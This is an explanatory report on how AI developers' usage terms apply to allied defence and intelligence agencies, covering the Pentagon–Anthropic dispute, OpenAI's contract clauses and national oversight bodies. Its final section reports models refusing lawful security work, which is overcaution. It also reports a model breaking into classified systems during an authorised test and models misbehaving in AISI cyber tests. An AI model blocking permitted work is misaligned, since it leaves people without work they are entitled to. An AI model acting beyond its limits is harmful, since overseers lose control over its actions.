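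The principles allow more than the weapons ban in OpenAI's public policy suggests. They do not rule out offensive military operations or help with choosing targets, though targeting gets closer scrutiny. They prohibit mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without human judgment, and uses that evade the law or oversight. Daybreak's terms are narrower, so an ally would need separate approval for offensive operations.

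In an intelligence alliance, it is hard to determine whose citizens a surveillance ban protects. In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic kept a limit on mass surveillance of Americans. The same wording in a contract with a British agency would not protect people in Britain. OpenAI's ban covers a government's surveillance of its own population and anyone else within its jurisdiction, so it would protect people in Britain from a British agency. But it would not stop that agency from monitoring another country's population on a large scale, or from sharing the results with that country's government. Only British law or another contract term could prevent that.

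### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI portal for staff. According to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Pentagon can't ban Anthropic's AI models* (2026), officials objected to a clause prohibiting mass surveillance of Americans and the building of autonomous weapons. They asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. In a memo to senior officials on 9 January 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military work (quoted in a court ruling reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026).

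Relations then got worse over a military operation. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* cites reports that American forces used Claude that month in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and that Anthropic asked the department how it was using the model. Officials worried that the company might try to block uses it disliked, and by this account that led the Pentagon to ask Anthropic and other developers to allow use for "all lawful purposes". SiliconANGLE instead dates the request to the talks about GenAI.mil.

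Anthropic would not give up its limits on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. It said AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. On 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk and ordered all federal agencies to permanently stop using its products. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts.

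Hegseth had made the designation under two laws, and the courts have disagreed about them. On 27 August, district court judge Rita Lin struck down one designation and the two wider bans. She called the government's evidence "slim" and found that the government had punished Anthropic for its views on AI safety. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that she described this as "unlawful retaliation".

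On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted Hegseth's argument that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In April the same court had refused to suspend the designation while the case continued, weighing a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

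Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Supporters of the request included Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. By 20 November the court had not decided, and the remaining designation was still in force. That day, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, noting that it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

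The Pentagon has not waited for the outcome. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that it was beginning to use "military-tuned frontier AI models". By 5 October it had stopped using Claude, according to a BBC report relayed by 정 (2026) in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*. It had aimed to stop by the end of August, but many of its systems relied on Claude, including Palantir's Maven Smart System, which staff use to sort and analyse information.

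### A developer's power over an allied government

The dispute suggests that a developer can insist on its terms when negotiating a contract with an allied government. Anthropic has kept both limits, even though it says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. A British or Australian ministry spends far less than the Pentagon and cannot order American contractors to avoid a company. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, thinks the fight could not have happened this way in Europe. An ally that disliked Anthropic's terms could reject the contract but would have little chance of forcing the company to change them.

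Anthropic can neither monitor a model nor switch it off once it is running on a customer's classified or air-gapped system. Its main remaining power is its control over new versions. The appeals court noted in April that the Pentagon relied on Anthropic for regular updates to Claude. If an allied agency broke Anthropic's terms, the company could withhold the next version, but only if it knew about the breach.

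A customer can also change suppliers, as the Pentagon did within about seven months of the designation. An ally might find this harder, because it needs another developer that is willing to supply it and has a model approved for its secret network. It could avoid some of the delay if its software already works with several models.

Some people object to developers having any such power. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. But he thinks a supplier of critical AI creates too much uncertainty for the armed forces if it keeps control over lawful military uses. Allied governments could make this argument more strongly, since their voters have no say over American companies or law. OpenAI partly agrees. In a statement about American law,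 it said it wants the democratic process to settle many of these questions and supports legislation on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

### The contracts that The Intercept obtained

Developers and defence ministries usually keep the terms of their agreements private. But The Intercept, an American news site, obtained more than 400 pages of the Pentagon's contract documents through a freedom of information lawsuit. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes the documents, many of them heavily redacted. They cover the contracts that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed in July 2025, and later amendments.

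Under these contracts the companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended uses included combat, automated decisions, logistics and intelligence. All four contracts also include a clause on two-way information sharing. Biddle concludes that the Pentagon expects the developers to influence how it uses their technology. Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, told him that engineers were working "in lockstep" with the Pentagon on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing.

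Engineers who build prototypes with officials learn which requests a model wrongly refuses and can adapt the next version accordingly. An ally that buys secure computing does not automatically get this kind of relationship. The announcements of Google's British and Australian contracts describe secure clouds and AI tools, not joint development of a model.

Most of the documents come from the original prototype agreements. Only one of the contracts, OpenAI's, reflects a model's use on classified networks. The Intercept is still waiting for the equivalent papers from the other companies, so the documents do not yet show what Google promised about its filters.

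OpenAI has published part of its classified contract with the Pentagon, and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI's statement on their agreement with the US Department of War* reproduces the wording. The contract allows the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes" but bars the system from controlling autonomous weapons on its own wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

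The clause bars using OpenAI's technology to direct autonomous weapons only where another rule already requires human control, although OpenAI summarises it as a ban on that use. The contract cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by its date, 25 January 2023, which may prevent a looser version from applying later. If an ally copied the clause, the new version would have to refer to that country's laws and policies, and OpenAI would need to check how much human control those require.

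The terms of the allied contracts are less accessible. The UK Ministry of Defence offers a redacted copy of its Palantir agreement on request. Australia's Department of Defence keeps the details of its Google deed confidential, and Canada's CSE will not discuss its contract with Cohere. Freedom of information requests may reveal more, as they did for Australia's memorandum with Anthropic, but they cannot be used to obtain contracts from Britain's intelligence agencies, which the Freedom of Information Act does not cover.

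### National rules and inspectors

An agency with an exception from the developer must still obey its own country's laws. Each of the three countries has general rules or plans for AI in defence, and separate bodies that oversee intelligence work.

| Country | AI in defence | Who authorises or inspects intelligence work |
|---|---|---|
| UK | JSP 936 puts into practice five principles from 2022, including human responsibility and reliability | The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's judges approve the most intrusive warrants, and inspectors check how agencies use their powers. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee also oversees the agencies |
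| Canada | The defence department and armed forces published an AI strategy in 2024 | The Intelligence Commissioner must approve some of CSE's activities in advance. The National Security and Intelligence Review Agency examines them afterwards, and a committee of parliamentarians can also hold reviews |
| Australia | The government exempted defence and the intelligence agencies from the AI policy it introduced for the public service in 2024 | The Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security inspects ASD and other agencies. A joint committee of parliament also oversees them |

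The inspectors' main job is to check whether an agency acted lawfully. If staff used a language model to search intercepted messages, inspectors would have good reason to examine it, because the law limits which messages staff may read and why. But they have no duty to enforce a developer's usage policy. If an agency used a model for something the law allowed but its contract prohibited, an inspector might notice and have no reason to object. The developer would object if it knew, but it would probably not see the breach on an air-gapped system.

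OpenAI's principles rely partly on public inspectors. Under the principles, an agency should set up high-risk uses so that oversight officials can examine them, with audit logs or software that detects misuse where the risk justifies it. OpenAI also offers to help regulators, courts and lawmakers understand the technology. Relying on inspectors could work well in countries that already have independent ones, if the inspectors have technical staff and the agency keeps records of how it uses the model.

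### The UK ministry's record-keeping

The Ministry of Defence does not centrally track the use of AI in policy documents, according to its reply to a freedom of information request, which Thomas reported in November 2026. The ministry leaves individual staff to verify what the AI has written.

This is partly justified. Officials have always been responsible for checking their own drafts, and a register of every AI-assisted paragraph would be a lot of work to maintain. The disclosure concerns policy documents, so it does not show how the ministry records AI use in intelligence or military operations.

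But the lack of central records makes mistakes harder to trace. If a model gave the wrong range for a missile and officials copied the figure into several papers, the ministry would have no central list of documents to recheck. It would also struggle to tell a parliamentary committee, or a developer, how often staff used AI for a restricted purpose. The ministry could use Google's logging tool to keep better records on its secret cloud, but it has not said whether it will.

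### Should allies get less restricted models?

Refusals can block lawful and useful work, as the US public health agency found with the commercial version of Claude. In OpenAI's own test, its general-purpose model refused nearly all the advanced security requests. An allied agency that defends hospitals or power stations needs answers to the same kinds of questions as an American one. OpenAI argues in its principles that democracies should not go without powerful AI while their adversaries use it with fewer scruples.

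The allies also face many of the same threats. In June 2026 the Five Eyes partners warned that advanced AI could sharply change cyberattacks and cyber defence within months, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. The article also covers the US National Security Agency's (NSA) use of Anthropic's Mythos. Senator Mark Warner said the agency's director had told him the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. A US official later said Warner had misunderstood and that the work was an authorised security test of internal networks.

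Even on the official's account, the NSA had a valuable way to find weaknesses before an enemy could. An ally without a similar model may leave the same kinds of weakness unfixed in networks that carry American secrets, so the United States has its own reason to share. Yet some NSA analysts lost access to Mythos 5 that month because of US export controls.

Joint operations also give allies a practical reason to have similar models. The British defence ministry is buying its Google cloud partly to exchange secret information with the United States. If American analysts have a model that can summarise hundreds of shared reports overnight and their British colleagues do not, the British will either work more slowly or depend on American summaries, which might contain mistakes or leave out details that matter more to Britain.

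The first argument against this is that the models could leak. If agencies use a model through the developer's own servers, a thief can't steal the weights from them, although a stolen account could still do harm. A copy on an ally's secret network is more exposed, for example to an employee with access to the machines, and nobody can recall weights once they are public. Each new country adds people and equipment that the developer has to trust. This is mainly an argument against sending out copies of very capable models, whether or not they refuse fewer requests, because a thief with the weights could probably train the refusals away.

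Oversight also varies between allies. OpenAI acknowledges that some important American allies "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework", and that powerful AI in any government's hands risks concentrating power. These concerns are weaker for the UK, Canada and Australia, which have inspectors outside the agencies. But after a developer gives these countries a less restricted model, it may find it harder to refuse the same to an ally whose agencies face less scrutiny.

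Losing visibility may be the hardest problem for the developer to solve. OpenAI accepts that it may see little of what happens in highly sensitive environments. A model with fewer safeguards can also misbehave even when the user means no harm, as some did in AISI's cyber tests. The developer needs to hear about such failures to correct the next version, but a secret agency may be reluctant to describe what it was doing when one occurred. The agency's inspectors could read the model's logs and report technical faults to the developer without revealing the operation, if the contract between the agency and the developer allowed it.
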